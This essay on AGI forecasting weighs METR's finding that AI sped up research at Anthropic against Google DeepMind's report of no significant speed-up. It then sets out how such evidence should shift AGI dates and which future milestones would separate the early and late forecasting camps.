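Many early dates depend on AI speeding up AI research, and two reports from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about whether it has. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

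METR put the plausible speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

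The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz places the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, though its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

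Both reports could be accurate. If AI makes people s times faster at a share f of their work and doesn't help with the rest, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

Anthropic's staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. METR treats the figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal polls. If it held for half the work that limits progress, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8 times. If it held for a fifth, the speed-up would be about 1.2 times, which a company could easily miss in its own figures. This calculation shows why a company can hand most of its coding to AI and still see little change if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding which to run.

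Google DeepMind may also have changed its assessment since. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but it is consistent with METR's finding.

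### From test results to AGI dates

How far an AGI date should move depends on what each camp would have predicted, so the dates shouldn't all move earlier by as much as the test forecasts were wrong. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2032 a 30% chance and thinks progress like 2026's was twice as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, so the chance rises to 46%. If the progress was only 1.2 times as likely, the chance rises to 34%.

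Erdil is nearer to the second case, since he doubts that benchmark scores are much of a guide to real work. There are reasons to agree with him. Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark, and companies can train on similar ones. Epoch AI says that RE-Bench's tasks are much cleaner than real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that METR's software tasks don't involve incomplete information or coordination with others, and that most evidence of gains from reasoning methods comes from mathematics and programming. Even in mathematics, proofs are only part of the work. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the Navier–Stokes problem, complained to Mint that OpenAI's 166-page solution was not at all clear.

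The two camps haven't clearly differed in short-term accuracy either. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Since 90% of the whole group expected HLMI by 2040, few of them can have belonged to the late camp. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risks, but a similar comparison for AGI dates would be more useful here.

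Revenue is harder for the late camp to dismiss than benchmark scores, because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. Erdil's own forecast extrapolates Nvidia's revenue, and his late date depends on revenue growth slowing with each doubling. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue doubled almost four times between the end of 2024 and July 2026, and it grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. Growth could still slow, since their $100 billion is a tiny part of the $20 trillion that he estimates remote workers earn. But almost four doublings without a slowdown are real evidence against his forecast, and better evidence than any mathematics score.

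### What would separate the camps

The next METR milestone, eight-hour software tasks, will test LEAP's forecasts (2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts) more than the camps themselves. Getting there from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes

log₂(8 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 1.4 doublings

which is less than six months at a doubling time of four months, and about ten at the older pace of seven. On either trend AI gets there by about March 2027. If it took until 2029, the early camp would have a serious problem. Success in 2027 would hurt the late camp less, because LEAP's experts already expect about twenty years between this milestone and AGI.

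A second measurement of research speed would be more informative. Kokotajlo's dates depend on AI's contribution to research continuing to grow, while Erdil expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit it. If METR measured progress at Anthropic again in late 2027, Erdil's forecast of 2045 would be hard to defend if the pace had reached five times the old one, and Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 would be hard to defend if it was still only double. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

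Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes putting the question to employees who understand exactly what such a speed-up means. Its author would expect AGI much sooner if the true figure were far higher than he thinks. He guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect it later if the figure were far lower than they think.

AI could also make a discovery that researchers recognise as the kind of work they do. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher suggested watching for an AI that proposes a new way to train models after their initial training, then shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.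 A delay of several years would support the late camp, though a few months' delay would be little evidence either way.

Tests of ordinary paid work bear most directly on Erdil's forecast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. The newest models complete substantially more of these projects than earlier ones. The argument that benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do desk work would largely fail if models matched the professionals on nearly all of the projects by 2030 and also met Epoch AI's staff standard. But if progress stalled well short of that while mathematics and coding scores stayed near perfect,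 Erdil would have been right about what the benchmarks were missing.

In 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute can check one of the 2022 tournament's forecasts. Both superforecasters and experts thought it very unlikely that Nick Bostrom would have affirmed by then that AGI exists.
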